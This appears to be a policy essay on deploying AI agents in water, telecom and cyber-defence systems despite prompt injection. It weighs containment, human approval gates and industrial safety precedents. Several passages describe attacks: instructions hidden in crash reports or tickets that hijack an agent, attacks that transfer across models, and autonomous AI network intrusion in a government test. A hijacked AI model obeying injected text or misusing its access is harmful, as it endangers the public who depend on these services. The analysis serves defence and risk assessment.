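An attack that works on one operator's agent may work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition in which a group of 63 nearly identical winning attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The paper suggests that the models may share a weakness, perhaps from their training to follow instructions, although contestants may also have copied the same well-known template. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most attacks suited one model and one target, but a significant minority worked elsewhere after small changes.

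Suppose 100 water utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious hijack in a given year. If the hijacks are independent, the chance that ten or more utilities are hijacked in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all the utilities run the same agent and a single attack works on every copy, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are hijacked in the same year. The expected number of hijacks is one a year in both cases, but simultaneous hijacks are harder to recover from. A utility that loses pressure can usually borrow crews, pumps and sometimes water from its neighbours, but not if they have lost pressure too.

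One reply is that operators can use different models, but the evidence for this is mixed. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often attacks that hijacked one model also hijacked others. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and expect it to work on weaker ones. These models are now old and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found high transfer rates between somewhat newer models.

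Local limits seem more useful than variety. An instruction to run pump 5 at a certain speed may be dangerous at one site, harmless at another, and meaningless at a site with four pumps. This protection disappears if a vendor sells all 100 utilities the same agent with the same default permissions and playbooks, because any gap in the defaults then exists at every site. But a shared vendor that detects an attack at the first site can block it at the other 99, provided the attacker hasn't hit them all at once.

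These replies do not resolve the concern about shared models, but that concern matters more to regulators than to individual operators. A single utility faces the same 1% risk whichever model its neighbours use, so it has little reason to pay extra for a different one. A regulator has to notice that most utilities have chosen the same agent, and perhaps require them to set their own limits or install new versions on different dates.

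### Risks the public did not choose

A water company's customers usually can't change supplier, and nobody asks them whether an AI agent may control the pumps. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the size of the difference and attributed part of it to dread and unfamiliarity. Both would also make people less willing to accept the risks of AI agents.

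However, outages that a better system might prevent or shorten also harm the public. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2018 that sustained power cuts cost US electricity customers about $44 billion a year. In July 2022, a faulty configuration change took down the network of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day. More than 12 million customers, who hadn't agreed to that risk either, lost service, and payments and some emergency calls failed.

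These figures show how much is at stake, but not how much agents would save. An agent that reduced the cost of US power cuts by 5% would save $2.2 billion a year, but the 5% is an assumption. There is better evidence for AI that doesn't read text. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several data centres, and its AI company DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. The system worked from sensor readings, so nobody could have hijacked it by putting instructions in a maintenance ticket. Operators can still get savings of this kind while they wait for prompt injection to be solved.

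The benefit lost by waiting is therefore how much better the agent would perform than the best alternative the operator would still allow. Suppose an outage normally lasts four hours, with engineers spending three hours finding the cause and one repairing it. An agent that finds the cause in ten minutes and starts the repair itself would shorten the outage to 70 minutes. If an engineer takes ten minutes to check the diagnosis first, the outage lasts 80 minutes. Requiring human approval thus keeps 160 of the 170 minutes saved, or 94%. The proportion would be much lower for faults that spread within seconds, but a language model may be too slow for those anyway.

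It also matters who benefits. If the agent mainly shortens outages, the people who bear the risk also benefit. If it mainly cuts the company's wage bill, the company is risking its customers' water for its own profit, unless it passes the savings on. Waiting and going ahead both impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them. That lack of consent is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the decision and for the company to publish what the agent can do, but it doesn't settle which option is better.

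### Agents as telecom network orchestrators

Telecom researchers have made one of the more detailed cases for letting agents act. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) argues that language models should coordinate the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core systems.

Operators already use small predictive models there, each with its own task. These models can conflict, as when one switches off equipment to save energy while another tries to increase capacity. They also do badly in situations unlike their training data, and they can't read a supplier's service notes. Gajjar and Shah propose an agent that would read alarms and logs, consult technical manuals, work out the cause of a fault, reroute traffic and open a repair ticket. The existing models would still make decisions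 that take milliseconds, within goals and limits set by the agent. Smaller language models would handle decisions that take between 10 milliseconds and a second.

In the paper's test, an agent checked network logs against official standards. When it received all the logs at once, it got every answer wrong. With a general-purpose retrieval method, it was accurate but used more than 1.6 million tokens. With a method designed for telecom data, it was just as accurate and used about 81% fewer tokens, roughly 300,000. This suggests that such agents could be affordable to run, but the test didn't measure how many faults they would fix or how many hours of service customers would gain.

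Gajjar and Shah describe an attacker who hides an instruction in a phone's crash report. The agent reads the report and obeys, giving one device maximum bandwidth. Because the proposed system shares data across the whole network, the attack could spread from the edge to the core. They write that without mathematically provable limits and further research, the design "will remain too vulnerable for real-world deployment".

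Even these advocates would impose a gate. Their concession matters especially in telecoms, where anyone with a phone may be able to put text into the logs. A water utility can at least restrict who files tickets, but a mobile operator has to assume that attackers can reach the agent, so it depends on the model to resist injected instructions and on containment to limit the damage if the model fails.

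### Deceived people and deceived agents

Attackers can deceive people too, so anyone who objects that they can deceive agents has to explain why that matters more. In a test reported in August 2026, CISA's team attacked two US organisations at the same time using the same methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the testers gained initial access to both. *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) describes how they used default passwords at a government services body to send email from an internal address. Staff trusted the messages, and the testers got onto four workstations.

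The same test also shows how differently organisations can respond to an attack. At the other organisation, a water and wastewater operator, staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body nobody responded, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones. Starks writes that the water operator's staff stopped the testers from going further, but IntelFusions writes that the testers took over the Windows domain, the system that manages users and computers, at both organisations.

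Because people differ, some may report an attack that deceives others. Suppose an attacker sends the same false clearance to one engineer at each of 100 utilities. It deceives five of them, and each of the other 95 has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^95, or about one in 22,000. If 100 copies of one agent read the same clearance, all of them may accept it, and the utilities might not discover the attack until it causes damage.

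An attacker can also practice on a rented copy of the model, but has no similar way to practice deceiving the shift engineer. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because an attacker who may get only a few chances to deceive one engineer without arousing suspicion can still send fraudulent emails to thousands of employees and needs only one to respond.

Another difference is that an engineer who ignores a procedure can lose their job or, in serious cases, face prosecution. These threats discourage carelessness and bribery in people but don't affect an agent. A court may still hold the company responsible for what its agent does, so victims may still be able to claim compensation. And the threat of punishment does little to keep an honest engineer from believing a convincing lie.

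The comparison also depends on whether the agent replaces the engineer or works alongside them. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of deceiving the engineer and a 2% chance of deceiving the agent, and their errors are independent. If either can change a pump's speed alone, the attack has a 6.9% chance of success. If both must agree, the chance is 0.1%. In practice, the engineer's judgement won't be independent once they have seen the agent's proposal, but even if they accepted half of the agent's bad proposals, the chance would be 1%, well below the 5% for an engineer working alone.

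People make mistakes too, which is a good reason not to demand a perfect agent. But this argument supports an agent whose proposals need an engineer's agreement much more than one that acts alone.

### Gates that may never open

Abdelnabi, Bagdasarian and David C doubt that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. If they are right, a rule that bars agents until someone does would be a permanent ban. The rule would have much the same effect if a solution came slowly. With a 5% chance of one each year, the average wait would be 20 years, about as long as many pumps last.

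Calling a ban a gate can also protect it from scrutiny, because its supporters then only have to show that research is unfinished. If they proposed it as a ban, they would have to explain why the use is unacceptable.

In reply, one can accept the word "ban" and defend it for particular uses. David C advises that a system may be unsuitable for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk. This implies that some uses should not go ahead, however long the ban lasts. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) takes a harder line on agents that do security work, concluding that organisations must either maintain several layers of fragile defences or regard such agents as an unacceptable risk. The paper compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in web pages and took decades of coordinated work to address. That comparison can also support going ahead, since businesses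 ran websites throughout those decades and put up with the breaches. However, an attack on critical infrastructure could cause physical harm, such as poisoning, that an attack on most websites could not.

Suppose an agent that controls chlorine dosing would save a utility $20,000 a year in chemicals, but a hijack that caused a harmful dose would cost $50 million in illness and compensation. Even without other risks, the agent is worth having only if the chance of such a hijack is below one in 2,500 a year. Nobody could show that the chance is that low for an agent that reads tickets and sets the dose with no independent limit. An agent that only summarises tickets might also save $20,000 a year, in engineers' time. If each hijack costs at most $5,000 in wasted crew visits, the summariser would at least break even with four hijacks a year.

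The objection to permanent gates therefore defeats a single rule for all agents, but not a ban on agents controlling chlorine dosing. A utility that imposes such a ban should state what would justify lifting it, such as an independent device that reliably blocks harmful doses. Otherwise, managers may keep the ban after the reason for it has gone, or drop it when a vendor announces a more resistant model, even though that doesn't address the reason.

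### Defence at machine speed

Waiting may leave operators exposed to attackers who don't restrict their own use of AI. This is part of the NCSC's case for Cyber Shield, a planned system of agents that would find and fix weaknesses across UK government networks and critical infrastructure. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the agency's view that AI already lets attackers cut reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. Under the plans, each organisation would control its own agents, the agents would share information, and malicious websites would be blocked automatically. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC admits that the project "faces significant delivery challenges".

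AI already helps people repair software. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Much of the world's computing infrastructure runs on Linux. Operators still have to install these fixes, and until they do, attackers can exploit the published weaknesses.

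The most striking evidence about attackers comes from a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with no human help, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

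The models started on a computer with network access but no login for the company's Windows systems. They had to recover an encoded form of the research department's administrator password, which would give them control of the department's Windows machines. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate under these conditions is above 78%.

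Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 9.30 a.m. on Saturday. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions affect what this means for a real operator.

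| Condition in the test | How a real attack might differ |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Harder through the public service, if the safeguards hold |
| Automated endpoint protection, but no security staff or incident response | Harder if somebody is watching and responds |
| Some Windows protections were off, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly in the simulation | Harder where they are on |
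| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Harder on an up-to-date network, easier on many neglected ones |
| A router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines | Harder where the outer defences work as intended |
| No real users, old equipment or cloud services | Often easier, because these add weaknesses, though cloud security tools may help the defender |
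| No person guided the models | Easier for a skilled attacker who uses the model as an assistant |

The result strengthens the case for AI in defence, because an attacker can now buy many hours of skilled work for the price of a hotel room. It doesn't establish that defensive agents must act without human involvement. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, whereas staff at the water operator in CISA's test isolated machines within 20 minutes. That is quick compared with a five-hour attack, but people can only respond if they notice the attack. An agent that sorted alerts for the government body might have enabled its staff to notice the intrusion, without having any power to change the network.

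The same result makes a badly contained defensive agent more dangerous. Such an agent reads logs, suspicious emails and malicious files, all of which attackers can write. It may also have permission to isolate machines or change firewall rules. The models in AISI's test had to spend hours getting the access that a defensive agent may have from the start. An attacker who hijacked a defensive agent could gain its access and the skills of the model behind it. The model's safeguards might prevent some of this, but an operator may have had to relax them for security work.

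Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defence is harder to automate than attack, even without a hijack (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers know when an exploit has worked and lose little when one fails. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has helped, and they work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Although the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, Chismon thinks agentic defence is not yet ready to rely on. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

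Fast responses can sometimes be combined with human approval. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from the Australian government, suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at machine speed while people keep control of high-impact decisions. An agent might isolate an office laptop immediately, since staff can reconnect it in minutes. It should not be able to disconnect a water utility's control servers, because an attacker could then plant false signs of an intrusion to trick the agent into causing an outage.

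The need for speed therefore justifies some defensive agents now. The best candidates either work where they won't encounter text written by attackers, for example by looking for flaws in the operator's own software, or take small actions that staff can easily reverse. Operators could also stop many AI-assisted attacks through ordinary patching and better passwords, without adding an agent for attackers to hijack. Martin's report on the rise in such attacks since September quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

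### Gating on the whole system

If containment can make a hijacked agent harmless, requiring its model to resist prompt injection before deployment seems to be the wrong condition. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, calls robust security "increasingly a systems problem" and lists narrow permissions, isolation, user confirmation and independent checks among the remedies. David C likewise puts more weight on limits outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it.

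David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a contractor's ticket could then do only what the contractor could do, such as file another ticket, so the contractor would gain nothing by hijacking it. The rule may be too strict, because a utility usually wants its agent to do things that contractors can't.

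Operators have a practical reason to base the decision to deploy on containment. The expected harm from an attack is pW, where p is the chance of a hijack and W is the harm a hijacked agent can do. For a thousand attempts against Claude Opus 5, the published results were compatible with a p between 2% and 74%, depending on how the attempts were related. Engineers can often estimate W much more precisely, from a pump's maximum speed or the largest possible payment. If W would be tolerable even if a hijack were certain, the operator doesn't need to know p.

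This works only if the operator can show that the limits hold. For one pump, engineers can send the controller every kind of forbidden command, confirm that it rejects them, and repeat the test after each change. But a cloud provider with 60 playbooks and 20 regions has 1,200 possible actions and 1.44 million ordered pairs. Two actions that are each safe alone may be harmful in sequence, such as moving traffic to a region and then restarting its servers. Longer sequences quickly become too numerous to test, so the provider needs broader limits, such as a cap on how much capacity can be out of service at once.

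Gajjar and Shah's telecom design has the same difficulty. They would treat the agent's output as a proposal, check it against formal rules and technical standards, and test it in a simulated copy of the network. These checks should catch a configuration that is invalid or would overload a mast. But giving one device maximum bandwidth may be valid, and the simulation might show no harm when traffic is light. The checks would stop it only if somebody had written a rule about which devices are entitled to that bandwidth.

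An operator that can't bound W has to rely on p, so a more resistant model is worth having even though nobody can say exactly how resistant it is. The argument for waiting is strongest in this case. An operator that still wants to go ahead can remove the agent's permissions until the worst remaining outcome is one that engineers can test for and the public could tolerate. If the agent is no longer useful by then, its value depended on powers that nobody knows how to contain.

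## How other industries accepted risks they could not remove

Chemical plants, airliners and power grids all run with dangers that nobody has managed to remove. Their regulators had to decide how much danger to allow and what to require of operators in return. A utility may want to know whether any of those decisions would justify using an AI agent it can't fully contain.

### British limits on the risk of death

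A chemical plant can kill people living nearby no matter how carefully its owner runs it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts such risks into three categories. HSE normally rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, and rarely asks for further action on a broadly acceptable one. Between these are tolerable risks, which an operator may run if it keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. This means it must adopt any measure that would reduce the risk, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

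Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers risks below one in a million per year broadly acceptable. For an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, the limit is 1 in 5,000 per year. That figure comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers accepted the risk from industrial sites on the residents' behalf. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different hazards.

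A risk must be below the upper limit before it can be accepted. Below that limit, the rule resembles ordinary risk acceptance but favours safety. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a device that independently limits a utility's chlorine dose would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, a benefit of £200,000. If the device cost £250,000, it would fail a simple cost-benefit test. The utility would probably still have to install it, because the cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

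Actual death rates have been far below the limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. But HSE says the limits "rarely bite", partly because public concern often matters more. It also expects operators to follow recognised good practice whatever their risk estimates show, so it is hard to tell how much the limits have contributed to safety.

HSE is stricter about new risks than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk above 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. The limit is stricter because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. The same reasoning supports a strict test before a utility installs an AI agent, because doing without the agent becomes expensive once staff depend on it.

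Outright bans are rare, but in 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, because nobody could find a control they trusted to work. An AI agent that doses chlorine with no independent limit on the dose presents a similar problem.

The framework is still in use. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, builds on the 2001 document. But the nuclear industry's use of it is under review. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government appointed a panel to report on this by June 2026 and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. The nuclear regulator's new methods should be in full use by mid-2027, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

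### One in a billion flight hours

Nobody can build an airliner whose parts never fail, so regulators accept the remaining risk on passengers' behalf when they certify a design. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a target for failure conditions that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or lower.

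British regulators derived this figure for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. They then assumed that those systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than 100 ways and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Manufacturers could not test this target directly, because they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. Engineers instead calculate the overall failure rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

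In addition to such calculations, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If a manufacturer can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one. Under that rule, an operator probably could not count one AI agent as a backup for another built on the same model.

The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. But those values protect passengers only if the manufacturer correctly judges how serious a failure would be. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not classed such a malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting pilots'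 response times, and the 2024 guidance does so, but the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on pilots' errors. A utility could repeat Boeing's mistake by assuming that the shift engineer will catch any bad pump setting.

### Safety integrity levels

No protective device works every time a plant needs it. Process plants assign safety integrity levels to devices such as pressure trips. The four levels are defined in IEC 61508, a standard not limited to process plants.

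| Safety integrity level | Function needed no more than about once a year: chance of failure when needed | Function needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The plant's operator decides what risk it will tolerate, then calculates how reliable its protection must be. Suppose dangerous overpressure would occur once in ten years without protection, and the operator will tolerate it once in 5,000 years. The pressure trip may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires safety integrity level 2. That figure holds only if the operator keeps testing the trip.

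These probabilities cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake has the same effect every time the same circumstances arise. The standard therefore prescribes software development and testing methods, which become stricter at higher levels, rather than asking developers to measure a failure rate. HSE's analysis of 34 control system incidents in *Out of Control* showed the need to look beyond hardware, tracing 44% of them mainly to mistakes in the specification.

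An agent's attack success rate does not establish its integrity level. The 0.2% rate for single attacks on Claude Opus 5 would fall within the range for level 2, but repeated attempts raised that rate, and the model's developers did not use the methods that the standard requires.

Many plants also have protective systems that are older than the standard. Their owners must still assess them, and the 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems* (2009) explains that owners remain legally responsible for reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable.

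### Software that fails in every channel

Nuclear plants protect their reactors with several redundant channels, so that one broken sensor or relay can't prevent a shutdown. But if all the channels run the same software, one mistake in it could disable them all at once. Engineers could not show that complex software was free of such mistakes. So the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy in 1993 that requires applicants to work through each accident in their safety analysis as though the software had failed in every channel. If that would disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Operators must also have independent displays and manual controls in the control room.

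For the systems that matter most to safety, NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) rejects the argument that careful engineering has made such a failure extremely unlikely, because experience is too limited to estimate the probability reliably. The staff would instead accept a calculation that assumes a deliberately high probability. Suppose a plant needs a safety function once in 100 years, and its backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Even if the software always failed, the plant would be unprotected only once in 100,000 years.

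The NRC made the policy more flexible in May 2023 but kept its central assumption. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) lets applicants use risk analysis and propose safeguards other than a backup of a different kind. They must still provide that backup if a common-cause failure would add significantly to risk and the other safeguards are inadequate. They may also propose an alternative to the manual controls if the plant would be just as safe.

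The NRC's staff say the 1993 policy has worked. It probably also contributed to slow modernisation. In 2011, 18 years after the policy, the Oconee plant in South Carolina became the first in the US to convert a reactor's protection system fully to digital technology.

Prompt injection poses much the same problem, because copies of a model can fail on the same input and nobody knows how likely that is. An operator following the NRC's approach would assume that an attacker had hijacked every copy, then check whether a safeguard that works differently from the agent would still prevent serious harm.

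### Processors with a flaw nobody could recall

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on nearly all modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker who can run code on the same machine can make the processor guess wrong and run instructions that read secret data, then recover the secret by timing later operations.

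The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, first advised people to replace the affected processors. It soon changed its advice to installing updates, because nobody could buy an unaffected processor of similar speed. Chip makers, cloud providers and computer owners accepted the risk by continuing to use the chips, without any official formally accepting it for everyone. They weighed each partial fix against how much it slowed the chips.

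The fixes did not end the problem. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), McIlroy and colleagues at Google concluded that software inside a browser could not reliably protect secrets from hostile code sharing the same memory. Chrome therefore put different websites in separate processes. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich got around a widely used defence with an attack called Retbleed. They found that patches against it slowed processors by 14% to 39%.

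Even so, there are few if any publicly confirmed cases of criminals using Spectre. Attackers usually have easier options than running code on the right machine and slowly extracting secrets. Spectre only leaks data, whereas a hijacked agent can take actions. The precedent therefore supports using a flawed component where separation limits the damage, as with the ticket summariser, much more than it supports letting an agent change pump settings. Computer owners had also bought their processors before they knew about the flaw, whereas a utility that installs an agent today already knows about prompt injection.

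### Controllers that obey any command

Many industrial devices communicate through Modbus, a 1979 protocol whose original version has no authentication. A controller that receives a valid command to change a setting carries it out without checking who sent it. Plant owners accepted this risk, often without explicitly deciding to, as long as outsiders could not reach the network. Secure versions of Modbus and similar protocols now exist, but replacing working controllers is slow and expensive.

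Isolation has protected many plants, but it fails when someone adds a connection or neglects one. In January 2024, attackers cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. The security company Dragos reported that they had used malware to send commands to the heating controllers over Modbus, a protocol with no built-in security. The attackers had probably entered the network months earlier through a vulnerable router.

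Even an AI agent that works as intended can weaken this kind of isolation. The owners who accepted unauthenticated controllers assumed that outsiders could not reach them. A utility that connects its ticket-reading agent to such controllers would therefore have to reassess the controllers as well as the agent.

### Who may accept the risk

US federal agencies require someone to take personal responsibility for a computer system's remaining flaws. Before a system goes into use, a senior official called the authorising official reviews its security plan, an independent assessment of its safeguards and a schedule for correcting weaknesses. The official can refuse, or accept the residual risk by signing an authorisation to operate. NIST's *Risk Management Framework* (2018) sets out the process. It sets no universal numerical limit on acceptable risk, so officials use their own judgement. An authorisation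 may expire on a fixed date, or continue as long as monitoring shows the risk remains acceptable.

Authorisation works only if officials are willing to refuse it. In 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management found that 11 of the agency's systems were running without a valid authorisation and recommended that its director consider shutting them down, but the agency kept them running. In 2015, it disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. The case shows how hard it is to withdraw permission from a system that an organisation already needs, although valid authorisations might not have stopped the theft.

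North American grid regulators have gone further and restricted who may accept a risk. The industry's first draft of mandatory cyber security rules allowed a power company to document an "acceptance of risk" instead of taking certain precautions. In 2008, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the industry to remove that phrase, along with another that let companies apply the rules using "reasonable business judgment". Several companies objected that nobody can eliminate all risk. FERC replied that this was probably true but missed the point, which was whether the remaining risk was acceptable for the whole grid. A single company's managers can't accept that risk for everyone, because an attack on one company's system can affect all the others.

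Some equipment could not meet the rules, and some precautions could cause harm. A badly tested security patch, for instance, might crash a control system. FERC therefore allowed exceptions, but a company had to justify each one, protect the equipment in another way, and plan to eliminate the exception eventually. The regional regulator or NERC, the industry's standards body, had to approve each exception.

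More than 15 years later, companies still need these exceptions. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) quotes an industry group that cites satellite clocks and door control panels that can't meet some requirements. Companies also complained that approval was slow and could delay security improvements. The new standards let companies declare exceptions themselves, but FERC refused to rely on occasional audits to check how they do so. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require alternative protection, collect a report on every exception and give FERC combined figures each year. The new standards become mandatory in July 2028, though companies may adopt them earlier.

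A rule on AI agents could work the same way. A utility that can't enforce limits in its old pump controllers might get an exception if it kept an engineer between the agent and the pumps, reported the arrangement, and planned to replace the controllers. FERC's experience suggests that some of these exceptions would last for decades. But a regulator could see from the reports if a hundred utilities had claimed the same exception for the same agent, which no single utility could see. FERC addressed a similar shared danger in a separate 2026 rule, which added checks on remote users of less critical grid systems because attackers might compromise many of those systems together.

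### Driverless cars in stages

Nobody has shown that a driverless car can handle everything it might meet on a road. California therefore gives permission in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a service to the public. State regulators accept the risk on behalf of other road users and can limit where the cars go.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

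In Waymo's case, the response was narrower and covered only freeways. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported the events in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A week later, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

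In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California acted anyway, because the cars could still handle a specific situation badly even if their average was good. It could remove freeways from the service without ending the rest of it. A utility could similarly give an agent a separate permission for each playbook, so that if one fails, staff would withdraw it and leave the others running.

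People have also interfered with driverless cars on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise one by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The trick was easy and worked on car after car. Miles of ordinary driving had given little indication of how often people would use it. The cars responded by stopping, which is usually safe at low speed but can block a street.

### When failures respond to the defence

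The aviation target and the integrity levels assume that failures don't depend on what the defender does. The two aircraft systems described earlier both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If an attacker can disable one of them at will, only the other's failure rate of once in 100,000 hours remains, and the danger is 100,000 times greater. If one attack disables both, having two systems gives no protection. The FAA recognises this limitation by excluding sabotage from its definition of external events and restricting its probability figures to "statistically controllable" hazards.

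Attackers can also choose when to strike. Suppose a wrong pump speed causes serious harm only when another pump is out of service, which is 5% of the time. Random errors would then cause serious harm 5% of the time, but an attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can wait until the other pump is out of service and cause it every time.

The numbers remain useful for equipment the attacker can't influence. Suppose a hijacked dosing agent could kill 50 people, and a utility wants to keep that risk below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year. (HSE didn't write the limit for water supplies, so this is only an illustration.) The utility can't estimate the chance of a hijack, so it assumes one every year. An independent device that blocks harmful doses must then fail less than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in integrity level 3. It needs a further margin if the attacker can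 keep trying until the device is broken. The calculation holds only if the device has its own chlorine sensor and no connection the attacker could use.

The NRC's assumption that every channel may fail applies best to deliberate attacks, because it never depended on the cause or probability of the failure. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures also mostly applies. Against an attacker, both need a stricter definition of independence. Two safety controllers from different manufacturers are unlikely to share a software mistake, but an attacker with one administrator password might be able to disable both.

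Security engineers often specify an attacker instead of a failure rate. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial systems, has four security levels, from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to defend against a defined type of armed attacker, and tests their guards with mock assaults. A utility could likewise specify an attacker who has a contractor's login, knows the agent's instructions and has practised on a private copy of the model. It could then require that the harm stay tolerable even if this attacker hijacks the agent.

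Authorisation to operate and the grid exceptions were designed with attackers in mind, so the difference doesn't undermine them. They settle who is responsible for the risk and who must know about it, but signing off on a risk doesn't make a hijack less likely or less harmful. FERC's objection to private risk acceptance is stronger for AI agents because many operators may share the same model.

Staged permission only partly works for AI agents. It limits the harm at each stage, but an attacker who finds a flaw while the agent can only schedule inspections has a reason to keep it secret until the utility lets the agent control pumps. The utility should therefore repeat its attack tests, with the new tools connected, each time before it extends the agent's powers.

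## What operators deploy today and how they justify it

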